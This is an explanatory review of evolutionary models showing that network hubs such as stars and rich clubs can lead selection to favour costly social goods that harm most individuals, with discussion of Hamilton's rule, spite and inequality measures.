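| 0 | −1.09 | 10.00 | 1/29 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 7.30 | 2/29 |
| 6 | 4.31 | 4.60 | 2/29 |
| 7 | 5.21 | 3.70 | 2/29 |
| 9 | 7.01 | 1.90 | 12/29 |

A producing hub's lead grows by 0.9 with each leaf that shares its type. A non-producing hub's lead shrinks by 0.9 with each such leaf, because the hub benefits from producing leaves and loses that benefit as it converts them. Producers therefore gain on balance when the hub shares its type with seven or more leaves, and non-producers gain when it shares its type with six or fewer.

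So it matters how often each situation comes up. The last column gives each situation's share, under drift, of all comparisons between the hub and a leaf of the other type. Each number of matching leaves from 1 to 8 accounts for 2/29 of these comparisons, while 12/29 happen when a single leaf differs from the hub. That share is large partly because most mutants start as a single leaf. Also, in any mixed state the next change is ten times as likely to be a leaf copying the hub as the hub copying a leaf, so most of the leaves soon match the hub.

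Producers lead by 7.01 − 1.90 = 5.11 in each of the twelve comparisons with a single odd leaf, or 61.3 in total. Non-producers lead by a total of 58.9 in the other seventeen, so producers have a net advantage of 2.4. For any b and c, the producers' net advantage over all 29 comparisons is 67.1b − 58c, which is positive if b/c > 0.864, the same critical ratio as the one calculated from the coalescence times.

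The same count works for a star with n leaves, and it shows why large stars are so favourable to producers. The coefficient of b is n² − 3n − 3 + 1/n, while the coefficient of c is only 6n − 2, so the critical ratio is roughly 6/n, or 6/N, for large stars. A larger star has more comparisons in the situation that favours producers, and in each of them the hub is further ahead because it has more contributors. The saving from not producing is still c per individual.

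### How large the star has to be

An ff-good always breaks even at b/c = 1, meaning that it raises the total payoff when b/c is above 1. A star needs at least eleven individuals for the critical ratio of an ff-good to be below 1. On a star, a pf-good breaks even at b/c = N/(2(N − 1)), which is only slightly more than one half, so its critical ratio has to be compared with that value instead of 1. The table gives the critical ratios under PC next to the break-even points.

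| Individuals (N) | Critical ratio, ff | Critical ratio, pf | Break-even ratio, pf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.017 | 1.857 | 0.556 |
| 11 | 0.864 | 1.415 | 0.550 |
| 13 | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.542 |
| 18 | 0.425 | 0.532 | 0.529 |
| 19 | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.139 | 0.510 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.505 |

The approximation 6/N is poor for small stars but better for large ones. For eleven individuals it gives 0.55, while the true figure is 0.86. For a hundred it gives 0.060, while the true figure is 0.062. Because the ratio falls towards zero as the star grows, a large enough star favours producers of any ff-good, however wasteful. If the good is worth a hundredth of what it costs, the star needs 604 individuals.

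For pf-goods on a star, the critical ratio drops below 1 at thirteen individuals. With b = 0.97 and c = 1, selection on that star favours producers, and each leaf ends up 0.03 worse off than if nobody produced. But the hub earns 10.64, so the population's total payoff is 10.28. A pf-good with b below c can therefore harm most of the population while raising its total payoff.

Selection can favour a pf-good that lowers the total only if the star has at least nineteen individuals. With nineteen individuals and c = 1, b must lie between 0.488 and 0.528. If b = 0.5, the hub receives 9 and loses 1, a net gain of 8, while each of the eighteen leaves has a net loss of 0.5, so the total is −1. With a hundred individuals, the range widens to between 0.064 and 0.505. For both goods, then, selection can favour producers who lower the total if the star is large enough, but the pf-good needs a larger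 star and a lower b.

### Stars joined at the hub

Under death-birth (DB) updating, a single star never favours producers, because the hub never competes with a leaf for a vacant place and so gains nothing from its high payoff.

This changes if the hub is linked to the hub of another star. Take two stars joined this way, each with eleven individuals, again with b = 0.9 and c = 1. Suppose everyone in one star produces and nobody in the other does. The producing hub earns 8, and its leaves earn about −0.92 each. The non-producing hub earns 0.08, and its leaves earn 0.

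If the non-producing hub's place becomes vacant, the candidates to fill it are the rich producing hub and ten leaves with a payoff of 0. With δ = 0.1, the producing hub takes the place with probability 0.18, twice its chance of 0.09 under drift. If the producing hub's place becomes vacant instead, the non-producing hub takes it with probability 0.10, because it is hardly richer than the leaves it competes with. Under DB, each leaf of the captured star then copies the new hub as soon as the leaf's own place becomes vacant.

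Solving for the coalescence times of this network gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 0.46 under death-birth (DB) updating and 0.45 under pairwise-comparison (PC) updating. Selection therefore favours a good with b/c = 0.9, which is well above both, even though the two stars together lose 2.2 when everyone produces it.

The formula that McAvoy and colleagues derive covers any number of stars, with every hub linked to every other. For m stars of n individuals each, the critical ratio of an ff- or pf-good under DB is close to

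((3m − 1)/(m − 1))/n

when n is large. That is 5/n for two stars, 3.5/n for five, and nearly 3/n for a great many. Under PC the corresponding figure is (6m/(2m − 1))/n, which gives 4/n for two stars and 3.3/n for five. In both cases the ratio goes to zero as the stars grow, so the difference between PC and DB that is decisive on a single star nearly vanishes on a cluster of them. For pp-goods the ratio approaches 1 under DB and (4m − 1)/(2m − 1) under PC, but it never goes below 1.

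Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, had already found that joined stars are exceptionally good for cooperation under DB. Like Allen and colleagues, they averaged payoffs instead of adding them up. For m large stars whose hubs form a ring, the critical ratio is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which falls from 5/2 for two stars towards 3/2 as m grows. If the hubs are instead all linked to one central individual, and each has far more leaves than there are hubs, the ratio is close to 2. They call a network a "super-promoter" of cooperation when its critical ratio is lower than its members' average number of neighbours. A ring of many stars qualifies, because its members have about two neighbours on average and its ratio is close to 3/2.

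These ratios are all above 1 and stay the same as the stars grow. With averaged payoffs, a hub with a hundred producing leaves earns no more than a hub with one. If payoffs are summed and the cost is fixed, the hub's income grows with its number of leaves. The same kind of network that encouraged mutually beneficial cooperation in one model then also favours goods that cost more than they yield.

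### Rich clubs

A network may also have several hubs that share the same followers. In a "rich club", m core members are linked to one another and to all n peripheral members, who are linked only to the core. McAvoy and colleagues offer it as a simplified picture of an oligarchy. The star is a rich club with one core member.

Under PC, selection also favours wasteful ff-goods here if the periphery is large enough. When n is large, the critical ratio for a pf-good is close to 2(4m − 1)/n. The ratio for an ff-good is m times as large, and the ratio for a pp-good approaches 4m − 1. A larger core needs a larger periphery. By the exact formula, the ratio for an ff-good falls below 1 with 10 peripheral members for a core of one, 34 for a core of two, and 292 for a core of six.

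With pf-goods and a core of six, the ratio falls below 1 once there are 85 peripheral members. But that network is so well connected that a pf-good raises the total payoff even when b is only slightly more than a twelfth of c. There must be at least 587 peripheral members before selection can favour a pf-good that lowers the total payoff.

A larger core is worse for producers because its members share what the periphery provides. Every peripheral producer divides its good equally among the whole core, so a core member that doesn't produce receives as much from the periphery as one that does, without giving anything up. But in a cluster of stars, each hub has its own leaves, most of which have copied its type, so a producing hub has mainly producing leaves while a non-producing hub has few.

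Under DB, when a place in the periphery becomes vacant, only core members compete for it, and the producers among them are at a disadvantage because of the cost of producing. Their wealth helps them only when a place in the core becomes vacant and they compete with the much poorer periphery. As the periphery grows, the critical ratio for ff-goods approaches 4m(2m − 1)/(m − 1), which is 24 for a core of two and about 53 for a core of six. For pp- and pf-goods, selection does not favour producers at all in this limit. A few rich individuals surrounded by many poor ones are therefore not enough under DB for a good that costs more than it yields to spread. A hub's income also has to depend on its own type spreading among its neighbours.

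### Networks that nobody designed

Stars, clusters and rich clubs were chosen because their symmetry makes the formulas manageable. To see whether less regular networks behave in the same way, McAvoy and colleagues generated a million networks of 100 individuals by preferential attachment, in which individuals join one at a time and are more likely to link to those who already have many links. Each newcomer made a single link, so the networks contain no closed loops, and they tend to have a few hubs and many individuals with only one neighbour.

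Under PC, the critical ratio for ff-goods was often below 1 on these networks. When b/c equalled this ratio, most of the population was worse off when everyone produced than when nobody did. So the result seems to need something like a local star, but not one individual linked to all the others.

To look more closely at why, McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, studied one preferential-attachment network of 50 individuals under DB, with b = 0.9 and c = 1. Their model allows mutation at any rate, so they tested whether producers make up more than half of the population on average. When mutation was rare, producers of ff-goods did, both in the weak-selection calculation and in simulations with δ = 0.05 that ran for 100 million generations.

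Their explanation is the same as for the star. A few neighbours of a hub become producers by drift, then the hub does too, and its large payoff helps its type spread to the places around it. The leaves next to a producing hub probably got their type from it, and they give it all or most of what they produce. A rival elsewhere in the network is less likely to have producers around it, because any path from it to the producing hub runs through other well-connected individuals. The producing hub therefore receives more than its rival, although it bears a cost that the rival may avoid.

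Frequent mutation interferes with this because many of the hub's copies are non-producers. As the mutation rate rose, the producers' advantage on the network shrank to zero and then became slightly negative.

The result also disappeared when McAvoy and Wakeley replaced the network with an Erdős–Rényi network, in which each possible link exists with the same probability. Most individuals in such a network have a similar number of neighbours, and few well-connected individuals are surrounded by poorly connected ones. A producer's neighbours therefore divide their goods among more recipients, and less comes back to the producer. With b = 0.9 and c = 1, selection did not favour producers of ff-goods, but with b = 5 it did, provided that mutation was not too frequent.

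Weak selection can favour an ff-good that lowers the total payoff on a star of eleven individuals, but not on any smaller network. McAvoy and colleagues examined all 11,989,763 networks with at most ten individuals, and even the lowest positive critical ratios for ff-goods were above 1 under both PC and DB. The star of ten came close, at 1.017 under PC. For pp-goods, the lowest ratios were far higher under PC, starting at about 9, and were around 2.3 under DB.

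The real social networks in the same paper give similar results. For a karate club that an anthropologist mapped in the 1970s, the critical ratio for ff-goods under PC is 4.0. For a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, it is 2.6 under imitation updating (IM). Selection on these networks therefore favours ff-goods only if they raise the total payoff. The scientists' ratio for pf-goods is 0.85, and a good above that ratio also raises the total. A connected network of 379 people has at least 378 links, so a pf-good raises the total whenever b is more than about half of c.

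Two networks are too few to estimate how common the wasteful outcome would be among real populations. In every example where it occurs, one or more hubs are surrounded mostly by individuals with few or no other links.

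## Is this consistent with Hamilton's rule?

The best-known condition for the evolution of helping is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. According to this rule, selection favours a trait that makes its bearer help another individual if

rB > C,

where C is what the helper loses, B is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, a measure of how likely the recipient is to share the helper's heritable type. The capital letters distinguish these quantities from the payoffs b and c.

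Selection on the star with ten leaves favours producers who lose 1 to give 0.9, which seems to violate this form of the rule. In this form r is never more than 1, because nobody is more likely to share the helper's type than the helper itself, so helping seems to require B > C. Even if every recipient were certain to be a producer too, rB would be only 0.9, less than C = 1. In *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, Krupp and Maciejewski (2022) call the requirement that B > C a widespread if tacit assumption.

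### Payoff and reproduction

Hamilton's B and C are effects on reproduction. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* measured these effects in a field test on small birds that sometimes help to raise other pairs' young. Helping lowered a helper's survival rate by 0.23, which meant about 0.06 fewer future male recruits (sons that join the breeding population) for the helper. It also added about 0.29 male recruits to the helped brood. After weighting by relatedness, which was 0.16 between helper and brood, the gain from the brood alone was 0.047 and the loss was 0.029, so the rule holds.

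In the network model, b and c are payoffs, and a payoff affects reproduction only by changing who copies whom. McAvoy and colleagues define a position's fitness as its reproductive value, plus the reproductive value of the positions it can expect to take over in the next update, minus the value it can expect to lose by being taken over itself. Their formulas imply that, under pairwise comparison (PC) and weak selection, one extra unit of payoff at position k raises k's fitness by δπ_k/(2N) and lowers the total fitness of k's neighbours by the same amount.

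On the star with ten leaves, the hub's reproductive value is ten times a leaf's, so a unit of payoff is worth ten times as much fitness at the hub.

Take the fitness that a leaf gains from one unit of payoff as the unit of fitness. A payoff of 1 to a leaf then gives +1 to that leaf and −1 to the hub, and a payoff of 1 to the hub gives +10 to the hub and −1 to every leaf. With b = 0.9 and c = 1, producing has these effects:

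| Producer | Effect on the producer | Effect on the others | Sum weighted by relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf | −1.9 | hub +10, each other leaf −0.9 | +0.22 |
| The hub | −10.9 | each leaf +1.09 | −2.01 |

When a leaf produces, it loses 1.9 units of fitness (C in Hamilton's rule) and the hub gains 10 (B). In payoff, however, the leaf loses 1 and the hub gains 0.9.

The last column weights each effect by the chance that the affected individual shares the producer's type. Under drift, when both types are present, the hub and a leaf share a type with probability 0.816, and two leaves do so with probability 0.746. When a leaf produces, it loses 1.9, the hub gains 10 and the other nine leaves lose 8.1 in total, so the weighted sum is −1.9 + 0.816 × 10 − 0.746 × 8.1 = 0.22.

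We can turn this calculation into Hamilton's rule by measuring the hub's relatedness to the producer relative to that of the leaves who lose out, as Krupp and Maciejewski do. This gives r = (0.816 − 0.746)/(1 − 0.746) = 0.275, so rB is 2.75, which exceeds the cost of 1.9. On the star of 500 with b = 1/10 and c = 1, a producing leaf gives up 1.1 units and the hub gains 50.9. With r = 0.25, rB is about 12.8, so the rule holds easily for the leaves, although the good yields only a tenth of what it costs.

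The hub, by contrast, does not satisfy the rule, because its loss of 10.9 equals the combined gain of the leaves, whose relatedness to it is below 1. Selection on the trait depends on the sum of the effects at both positions, because a producer produces wherever it is. The ten leaves contribute +2.16 and the hub −2.01, so the sum is about +0.15. For general b and c, the sum changes sign at b/c = 0.864, the same critical ratio as before.

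Krupp and Maciejewski discuss the ff-good result directly. They compare the cost c to a peripheral individual with the benefit b that it gives, and conclude that production at the periphery would seem to be "extraordinary self-sacrifice", their term for bearing a cost greater than the benefit given. On the star, the cost does exceed the benefit in payoff, but in fitness the benefit B is more than five times the cost C. They also suspect that the result comes from update rules that make individuals copy better-off neighbours to their own detriment. "Make" is too strong for PC, under which a leaf often keeps its type, but they are right that a leaf in this model never finds out what it would earn by doing the opposite.

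### Who gets the credit for an effect

Inclusive fitness accounting adds up an individual's effects on everybody, each weighted by relatedness. To use it, one has to decide which individual causes each effect. When a leaf's gift makes the hub richer, the other leaves lose fitness because they now face a stronger competitor. McAvoy and colleagues ask whether to attribute this loss to the giver, the recipient, or both. They call the choice "rather arbitrary and artificial" even in their simple model, and adopt the convention of attributing all of a good's effects to whoever produced it.

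The alternative is to sort effects by who experiences them and add up how everyone's behaviour changes one individual's fitness. On the star with ten leaves, this gives a very different breakdown of the same process. A producer at the hub now has a fitness effect of +70.70, because it tends to be surrounded by producing leaves, and each producing leaf has one of −7.05. The total, 70.70 − 70.55, is again about 0.15.

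The totals must agree. In any state, the change in the weighted share of producers depends only on the effects that producers have on producers, including themselves. These effects can be listed in a table with a row for each giver and a column for each receiver. Inclusive fitness adds up the table by rows and the other method adds it up by columns, so they reach the same total. The totals remain equal when averaged over the states that a drifting population passes through, so both methods give the same direction of selection.

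Sorting the effects by giver or by receiver changes how one describes the result. Sorting by giver shows selection favouring production in the leaves, whose payoffs fall when everyone produces, and opposing it at the hub, which gains most. Sorting by receiver shows the hub's success driving production at the leaves' expense. The two descriptions are equally correct as predictions.

### A total that cannot change

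The effects in each row of the table above add up to zero (−1.9 + 10 − 8.1 for the leaf and −10.9 + 10.9 for the hub). *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) contains the general result that total fitness is the same in every state if population size is fixed and fitness is weighted by reproductive value.

Copying only transfers places. When a leaf copies the hub, the hub gains the leaf's reproductive value of 1/20 and the leaf loses it. Payoffs change how likely such transfers are, but in every transfer one individual gains what another loses.

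When everyone on this star produces, the payoffs add up to −1.1, but the corresponding fitness effects, +89.1 for the hub and −8.91 for each leaf, add up to zero. They would also add up to zero if b were 9 and the good greatly raised the total payoff. We therefore can't tell from fitness whether a good produces or reduces wealth. The population's size stays the same, so it can be worse off only in payoff.

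This limits what the result can mean in biology. Suppose payoffs affect how many young an animal has, and the number of breeding sites is fixed. If every animal has fewer young, in the same proportion, fewer surplus young compete for each vacant site, but the sites still get filled. The number of breeding adults stays the same, so "worse off" would have to refer to something else, such as poorer condition, less food or more effort. "Worse off" is easier to interpret if the model describes people copying one another's habits, because payoffs can then stand for money or time, which matter to people whether or not they affect reproduction.

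The analysis is different for populations whose size can change. *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019) criticises the usual assumption that a birth can happen only when a death has freed a place. If births and deaths are separate events, changes in average fitness change the population's size. A wasteful good might then shrink the population that produces it.

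### Competition close to home

If every gain in fitness is somebody else's loss, whether selection favours helping depends partly on who loses. In 1992 the biologist Peter Taylor studied altruism in a population divided into patches, where some of the young stay at home and others disperse. When few disperse, neighbours are closely related, which favours helping them. But a helped neighbour's extra young then compete for places with the helper's other relatives. As *Kin selection of time travel* summarises his result, the two effects cancel exactly, so the favoured level of altruism does not depend on how many individuals disperse.

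Regular networks under PC behave similarly. On a grid of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, a producer's gift raises its neighbours' fitness at the expense of the neighbours' own neighbours, who include the producer. On average, the neighbours' neighbours are slightly more closely related to the producer than the neighbours are, with mean coalescence times to the producer of 98 and 99 respectively, so the gift brings no advantage even before its cost is counted. The condition for selection to favour producers does not depend on the number of neighbours, just as Taylor's condition does not depend on dispersal.

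Under death-birth (DB) updating, the losers are three steps from the producer, with an average coalescence time of 122, so non-producers bear more of the loss and selection can favour producers on the grid.

On the star, the benefit goes to the hub, whose relatedness to a producing leaf is 0.816. The loss is spread over all ten leaves, including the producer, and their average relatedness to the producer is 0.772. The difference in relatedness is small, but the hub turns each unit of payoff into ten units of fitness.

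Competition can also be so distant that r exceeds 1. Krupp and Maciejewski give an example in which the helper's relatedness to both the recipient and its own neighbours is 0.8. If the recipient stays at home, selection favours no sacrifice. If it moves away after receiving help and competes only with strangers, r is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, and selection favours sacrifices of up to four times the benefit, so the helper can lose more fitness than the recipient gains. The result for the star does not depend on r exceeding 1, since r there is only about a quarter.

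*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists other conditions that prevent Taylor's cancellation, such as groups that can grow, empty sites to expand into, and relatives who disperse together. Rodrigues (2018), in *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality*, includes both complications in a single version of Hamilton's rule, which multiplies the costs and benefits by the reproductive value of each party's offspring and subtracts a separate term for the cost of competition among relatives. Weighting by position, as on the star, is therefore standard in this field.

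### Paying to harm others

If the critical ratio is negative, the condition for producers can hold only if b is negative too, so a "producer" gives up c to make its neighbours worse off. McAvoy and colleagues call such behaviour spiteful. On a regular network under PC, selection favours it if the total harm done is more than N − 1 times c. In a population of 100, an individual must therefore do more than 99 units of harm for each unit it loses.

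In a well-mixed population, for example, an individual might give up 1 unit of fitness to do 150 units of harm, spread evenly over 99 others. Each of them loses about 1.5 units, so the individual ends up ahead of everyone it competes with.

For a given network, type of good and update rule, the critical ratio has only one sign, so weak selection can favour either the helpful version of the good or the harmful one, but never both. But the sign can differ between types of good. In a rich club with a core of six and a very large periphery, the critical ratio under DB is about 53 for ff-goods and about −2.9 for pf-goods. Selection on this network can therefore favour both dividing a large benefit among one's neighbours and paying 1 to take 3 from each of them.

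Researchers disagree about whether to call such harm "spite". Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that indiscriminate harm evolves only when it benefits the actor, which makes it selfish. True spite, they say, also lowers the actor's fitness, and evolves only if the actor singles out less related victims. The well-mixed example fits their description of selfishness, because the actor's fitness rises exactly when selection favours the behaviour. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* calls such behaviour weak spite. It also describes a model in which strong spite, which lowers the actor's fitness too, evolves when individuals damage the environment that others will later inherit, even though they don't recognise their victims.

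A common biological example is the production of bacteriocins, toxins that bacteria make to kill competing strains. Making them reduces the producer's own reproduction, sometimes by killing it. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, production should peak when relatedness within an infection is intermediate, because the producer then has both relatives to benefit and rivals to kill.

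Harmful prosociality differs from all of these because b is positive and every producer benefits its neighbours. On the star, a leaf's production raises the hub's payoff and lowers only the leaf's own. It also lowers the fitness of the nine other leaves. But in a population of fixed size, any act that raises one individual's fitness must lower somebody else's, so lowering another's fitness cannot distinguish spite from help.

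### What the inclusive fitness dispute changes

In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that inclusive fitness theory rests on restrictive assumptions and adds nothing to a direct analysis of natural selection. Many biologists defended the theory in reply. Nowak also helped produce the result on social goods, but the dispute hardly affects that result. The disputed assumptions include weak selection and effects that add up, and McAvoy and colleagues point out that both hold in their model, so inclusive fitness is well defined there and is, in their words, "an alternative accounting method" for the same result.

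The equivalence does not extend to strong selection, so it does not cover the finding that the star spends 64% of the time with everyone producing. Hamilton's rule also has a more general form, which obtains r, B and C by statistical regression on the population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that this form applies to every case of natural selection, even without relatedness, and that what the rule explains is therefore open to debate. The general form is guaranteed to be consistent with the result for wasteful goods, so that consistency tells us little. The version worked out for the star is more informative because its r, B and C come from the network and the update rule, and could have failed to satisfy the inequality. Below a b/c of about 0.41, they fail to satisfy it even for the leaves.

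## Who loses when everyone produces, and how unequal are the payoffs?

When everyone produces, the type of good and the shape of the network determine who loses. An individual with k neighbours receives the following payoffs.

- With a pp-good it is k(b − c), so either everybody gains or everybody loses.
- With a pf-good it is kb − c. An individual loses if it has fewer than c/b neighbours.
- With an ff-good, each neighbour j gives b/k_j, where k_j is the number of neighbours that j has. The payoff is b times the sum of 1/k_j over all neighbours, minus c.

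With an ff-good, an individual whose only neighbour has no other links breaks even at b = c, but if that neighbour has 50 links, the individual breaks even at b = 50c.

### Payoffs on a star

On a star of N individuals, the formulas reduce to one payoff for the hub and one for each leaf.

| Good | Hub | Each leaf | Leaves lose if |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp | (N − 1)(b − c) | b − c | b < c |
| ff | (N − 1)b − c | b/(N − 1) − c | b < (N − 1)c |
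| pf | (N − 1)b − c | b − c | b < c |

With 500 individuals and c = 1, a good that is worth a tenth of its cost and one that is worth twice its cost give these payoffs:

| Good | b | Hub | Each leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pp | 0.1 | −449.1 | −0.9 | −898.2 |
| ff | 0.1 | 48.9 | −1.0 | −450 |
| pf | 0.1 | 48.9 | −0.9 | −400.2 |
| pp | 2 | 499 | 1 | 998 |
| ff | 2 | 997 | −0.996 | 500 |
| pf | 2 | 997 | 1 | 1,496 |

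The wasteful pp-good hurts the hub most, because the hub has to supply 499 gifts. Selection never favours that good, but under pairwise comparison (PC) it favours all four ff- and pf-goods in the table, because the critical ratio for both types on this star is about 0.012.

The ff-good with b = 2 doubles what each producer puts in, but 499 of the 500 individuals, the leaves, lose almost their whole contribution. Each extra unit of b adds 499 to the hub's payoff and 0.002 to a leaf's, so the leaves break even only when b is 499 times c. With the pf-good, an extra unit of b adds a full unit to each leaf's payoff.

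For ff- and pf-goods, the hub and each leaf incur the cost c once, so lowering c raises everyone's payoff by the same amount and doesn't change the gap between the hub and a leaf. That gap is (N − 2)b for a pf-good and slightly more for an ff-good.

These payoffs apply only while everyone produces, which is not always the case. McAvoy and colleagues calculated that, at the most favourable strength of selection, the star of 500 spends about 66% of its time with everyone producing when b = 2, and 64% when b = 0.1. Everyone gets 0 the rest of the time. Over a long period, the average payoff is therefore about −0.66 for a leaf and 658 for the hub when b = 2, and about −0.64 for a leaf and 31 for the hub when b = 0.1.

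### A core of six and a thousand followers

On a rich club with a core of 6 and a periphery of 1,000, weak selection under PC favours producers of an ff-good with b = 0.5 and c = 1, for much the same reason as on the star. The good's benefit-to-cost ratio is 0.5, which exceeds the critical ratio of 0.28 given by the exact formula of McAvoy and colleagues.

When everyone produces, each of the 1,000 peripheral members divides its 0.5 equally among the six core members. Each core member receives 83.3 from them, plus a negligible amount from the other five core members, and loses 1 by producing, which leaves it with 82.3. Each core member divides its own 0.5 among 1,005 neighbours, so a peripheral member receives about 0.003 in total and, after losing 1 by producing, ends up with −0.997.

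| | Members | Payoff each | Payoff together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 6 | 82.3 | 494 |
| Periphery | 1,000 | −0.997 | −997 |
| Everyone | 1,006 | −0.5 on average | −503 |

The periphery gives up 1,000 units. The core gains 500 and the other 500 are lost, because each unit put into the good produces only half a unit of benefit.

McAvoy and colleagues remark that a rich club can hold more than 100% of the total wealth. This is possible because payoffs are counted from a baseline of zero, so some members can end up in debt. The example above can't be used to calculate a share because its total is negative. With b = 2 instead, the 1,006 members together gain 1,006. The core has 1,994 and the periphery has −988, so the six people in the core hold 198% of the population's total gain. Their holdings equal that total plus what the periphery has lost.

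As the periphery grows, the core's share approaches b/(b − c), which is 200% when b is twice c and 1,100% when b is 10% larger than c. In the club with 1,000 followers, peripheral members lose and the core's share exceeds 100% until b/c reaches 167.5.

Harm on this scale can also occur without PC or a wasteful good. Under death-birth (DB) updating, the critical b/c ratio for an ff-good on the same club is about 55. Selection therefore favours a good with b = 60 and c = 1, which creates a large surplus, yet each of the thousand peripheral members still loses 0.64.

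### A network of 379 scientists

The star and the rich club are extreme by design. The co-authorship network of 379 scientists is a less artificial case because the network is real, but the results are calculations of what would happen if the scientists played the model's game under weak selection. Nobody observed them bearing costs, passing benefits to their co-authors or copying one another. McAvoy and colleagues chose imitation updating (IM) here, reasoning that scientists can see what several of their collaborators are doing.

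| Good | Critical ratio | Who loses at that ratio if everyone produces |
|---|---|---|
| pp | 7.21 | nobody |
| ff | 2.57 | 75 of 379 |
| pf | 0.85 | those with a single co-author |

At the threshold for ff-goods, b/c = 2.57, the average payoff is 1.57 times the cost of producing, but 75 scientists, almost 20%, would be better off if nobody produced. It follows from the payoff formula that a scientist with one co-author loses if that co-author has three or more collaborators. A scientist with two co-authors loses if each of them has six or more.

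The number of losers falls slowly as b/c rises and reaches zero only at 34. That is the ratio one would expect if the worst-placed scientist had a single co-author with 34 collaborators. So for any ff-good with b/c between 2.57 and 34, selection favours producers and the total payoff rises, but at least one scientist is still worse off.

The harm from a pf-good is milder. Just above the threshold, b is 0.85 times c, so a scientist with one co-author loses 0.15 of the cost, and scientists with two or more co-authors gain. McAvoy and colleagues still found wealth more concentrated with both ff- and pf-goods than with pp-goods, with a smaller group holding half of it.

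The gap between the ratio at which selection favours an ff-good and the ratio at which the last individual stops losing varies a good deal between networks.

| Network | Update rule | Selection favours an ff-good above b/c = | Nobody loses above b/c = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of 500 | PC | 0.012 | 499 |
| Rich club, 6 and 1,000 | PC | 0.28 | 167.5 |
| Rich club, 6 and 1,000 | DB | 55 | 167.5 |
| 379 scientists | IM | 2.57 | 34 |
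| Grid of 100 | DB | 4.26 | 1 |

The order is reversed on the grid, so nobody is harmed there. The total payoff turns positive at b/c = 1 in all five cases, so looking only at the total would miss most of the harm overall and all of it on the scientists' network.

The last column can also change when a network breaks up. The karate club that McAvoy and colleagues studied eventually split into two groups, and the split lowered the ratio above which nobody loses.

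### Inequality and harm are different things

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, does not show whether anyone is worse off than before. It is 0 when everyone has the same payoff and approaches 1 when one individual has everything, but only if no payoff is negative. In the rich club, the ordinary formula gives 1.98 with b = 2 and −0.99 with b = 0.5. The second value is negative because the average payoff in the denominator is negative.

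*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), a study of a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network, uses two measures to deal with this. The first is an adjusted Gini coefficient, which stays between 0 and 1 because it divides by the sum of the payoffs' absolute values. The second is "harm prevalence", the share of individuals whose accumulated payoff is negative. For the rich club of 1,006 with c = 1, the measures have the following values for three goods that selection favours under PC.

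| Good | Harm prevalence | Adjusted Gini |
|---|---|---|
| ff, b = 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.33 |
| ff, b = 2 | 99.4% | 0.67 |
| pp, b = 30 | 0% | 0.50 |

The adjusted Gini is higher for the pp-good, which leaves every peripheral member 174 better off, than for the ff-good, under which nearly everyone loses their whole contribution. This is because the denominator uses the absolute sizes of payoffs, so the periphery's losses under the ff-good increase it and lower the index. Identifying harmful prosociality therefore requires directly counting the people with payoffs below zero.

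Most earlier work on wealth in network games is about inequality. A 2008 model by Santos, Santos and Pacheco is the closest to the present subject, and McAvoy and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own. Each individual starts a public goods game with its neighbours, so someone with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games. A cooperator contributes either c to every game or c in total, split equally among its games. The contributions to each game are multiplied by r and shared equally among all participants. In their 2008 simulations, Santos, Santos and Pacheco found that diversity in the number of neighbours promotes cooperation, especially when each cooperator contributes the same total. They also reported that the way individuals take part in these games can amplify inequality.

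In this model, if everyone contributes c to each game, each player gets back r times what they contributed, whatever the network, so nobody loses when r is above 1. If everyone instead contributes c in total, returns depend on the network. On a star with ten leaves, the hub gets back 3.42rc and each leaf 0.76rc. With r = 1.2, the total payoff rises by a fifth of what was contributed, but each leaf loses 9% of its contribution.

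But the harm is much more limited than with an ff-good. A contributor shares in its own good, and a leaf's own game has only two participants, so a leaf keeps much of what it would give away in the social goods model. Even on a very large star, a leaf gets back about three quarters of rc, so leaves stop losing once r exceeds 4/3.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) includes simulations in which every individual had to cooperate and each local pool was divided equally among an individual and its neighbours. Well-connected individuals still ended up richer because they drew on more pools. Inequality was greatest on preferential-attachment networks, moderate on random ones and slight on nearly regular ones. This supports the idea that network position alone creates inequality when everyone behaves identically. It does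 not show whether anyone's payoff falls below zero.

*Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks* (2025) also reported generally higher Gini coefficients on networks with hubs than on regular ones. In its simulations, though, the coefficient fell as cooperation spread. Defectors grow rich at the expense of the cooperators they meet, and this source of inequality disappears as cooperation becomes universal. This does not contradict the result on the star, where the comparison is with a perfectly equal population in which nobody produces and everybody has a payoff of 0.

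### When wealth feeds back into payoffs

In all of the models above, a rich individual plays for the same stakes as a poor one. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026) dropped that assumption in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*. Individuals begin with a wealth of 1 and add each round's payoffs to it. Pairs of neighbours play a donation game with stakes proportional to the poorer player's wealth, so that nobody risks more than they have. An individual then copies a neighbour under a rule like DB.

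In the main analysis, 4,000 individuals are arranged on a ring, each with two neighbours. When the stakes do not depend on wealth, cooperators win if the cost is less than half the benefit. When they do, the limit rises to about 0.695 of the benefit for the main settings, so the critical b/c falls from 2 to about 1.44. The critical b/c also falls on a square grid.

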